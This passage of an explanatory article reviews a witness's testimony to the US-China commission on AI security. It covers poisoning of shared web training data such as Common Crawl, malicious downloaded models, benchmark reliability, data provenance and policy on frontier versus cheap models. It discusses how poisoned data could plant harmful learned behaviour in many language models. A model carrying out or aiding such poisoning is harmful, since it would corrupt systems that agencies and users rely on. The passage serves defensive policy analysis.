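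Her warning about shared data does not depend on the exact number. Many American developers start from the same few collections of web text, which she called a "data monoculture". She cited Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as the main collection. If somebody poisons or censors that common source, the damage can spread to many models that look independent. A government agency that buys from several suppliers would then have less protection than it expects.

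In her written statement, Staheli contrasted this with China, whose leading laboratories have more control over where their data come from. In her answer to Miller, she said that Chinese developers use the same dataset too. Both statements can be true, but the second makes the weakness much less specific to the United States. A Chinese agency that poisoned the shared dataset would risk poisoning Chinese models too, unless it told their developers what to filter out.

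She also said that much of the problem may involve no attacker. Mislabelled examples and low-quality text written by AI can teach a model bad associations by accident. She therefore recommended checking data sources, using software and human reviewers to look for anomalies, training the model further on trusted data, and regularly auditing how the finished model behaves.

### What she proposed

Staheli wanted organizations to treat a downloaded model as warily as any other software from the internet. Hugging Face and the security company Protect AI had reported potentially malicious code from accounts that imitated the names of well-known AI companies. A flaw in one open model can also spread to the many others that developers build from it. She advised organizations to scan models before use, keep an inventory of them, and give AI agents access only to the tools and data they need. Keeping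 an inventory had already been a concern of hers at the Pentagon. The House Homeland Security Committee later found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

Her other proposals were mostly about measurement. Developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, she wrote, and small changes in the wording of a question or the scoring software can alter a result. Published scores often omit these details. She wanted independent evaluators, such as public bodies or accredited companies, to run tests under open rules and publish the results. She had made a similar complaint in her 2014 survey of security displays. In her statement, she did not name an organization for the job, not even NIST, or explain how an outside evaluator would get access to closed models.

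She also credited Chinese developers on this subject. A Chinese university group publishes a monthly comparison of Chinese and American models that covers safety and how often the models make things up. Staheli took this as emerging evidence that developers there track such problems and compete on them.

Staheli asked developers to publish at least a rough account of where their training data came from, how they collected it and what they filtered out. She accepted that full datasets would often remain trade secrets. A rough account would not help anyone find 250 bad documents among billions, but once someone had found them, other developers could check whether they had used the same source.

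Staheli wanted people who find weaknesses in AI systems to report them through established channels, as security researchers already do for ordinary software, and she wanted companies to share details of attacks they have seen. Both practices come from conventional cybersecurity, where she had spent most of her career. They should work well for malicious code but are less suited to poisoned models. A program's owner can usually issue a patch, but removing a learned behaviour from a model may require more training and leave doubt about whether it has gone.

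Staheli made the proposal closest to her old job when answering a question about allies. She said that people overlook the data needed for testing AI. Defence contractors and startups have told people in her part of the field that government mission data are sometimes hard to get, and without them a company can't show that its product works under the conditions it will face. She asked for better channels for sharing such data, both to build systems and to evaluate them. She did not say how to protect the data once more companies had them, although the hearing was about Chinese data theft.

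Staheli addressed most of this advice to the AI industry and research community and asked Congress for little that was specific. Lohn asked Congress to fund named agencies and pass a law requiring location monitoring on restricted chips. Commissioners would have had more work to do to turn Staheli's testimony into recommendations they could pass on.

### Frontier models and cheap ones

Late in the session Michael Kuiken, the commission's vice chair, suggested that China was succeeding with AI that was merely good enough, and asked whether American policy should encourage the same. Staheli replied that a national strategy should have two separate but related parts. For national security, she said, the country needs the best frontier models to keep its advantage and avoid being surprised by others' technology. In the wider economy, she said, cost is a main factor in whether people adopt a technology.

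Her example was Africa, where many people go online by phone and connections can be poor. Small models that run on a phone or in a modest data centre are likely to do better there than more capable models that need expensive computers. She had said in her opening remarks that predictions of how far Chinese AI will spread should consider cost as well as benchmark scores. This is sensible, and the House Homeland Security Committee later reached a similar view of the American market, finding no competitive American open model at the price and performance customers wanted.

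The two parts are harder to separate than her answer suggests. Using a cheap foreign model in a hospital or a water company is an economic choice, but by her own account of poisoning and malicious code it is also a security risk. The armed forces also have plenty of routine work for which a frontier model would be a waste of money. Staheli partly allowed for this when she told Kuiken that the government should match the technology to the use. She said the obstacle was the lack of a standard way to test whether a model is good enough for a particular job, which general benchmarks do not show.

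### The commission's annual report

The hearing was the fifth the commission held to prepare for its annual report to Congress. When Gregory Falco of Cornell University, another member of Staheli's panel, remarked that privacy was dead, Kuiken joked that this should be the title of the resulting chapter. The data chapter in the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, is titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize". The next chapter is about China's attempt to control AI technology, from chips to model weights. Staheli discussed subjects covered in both chapters, but the commission already shared some of her ideas about open models and industrial data before she testified, so the overlap is weak evidence that she influenced the report.
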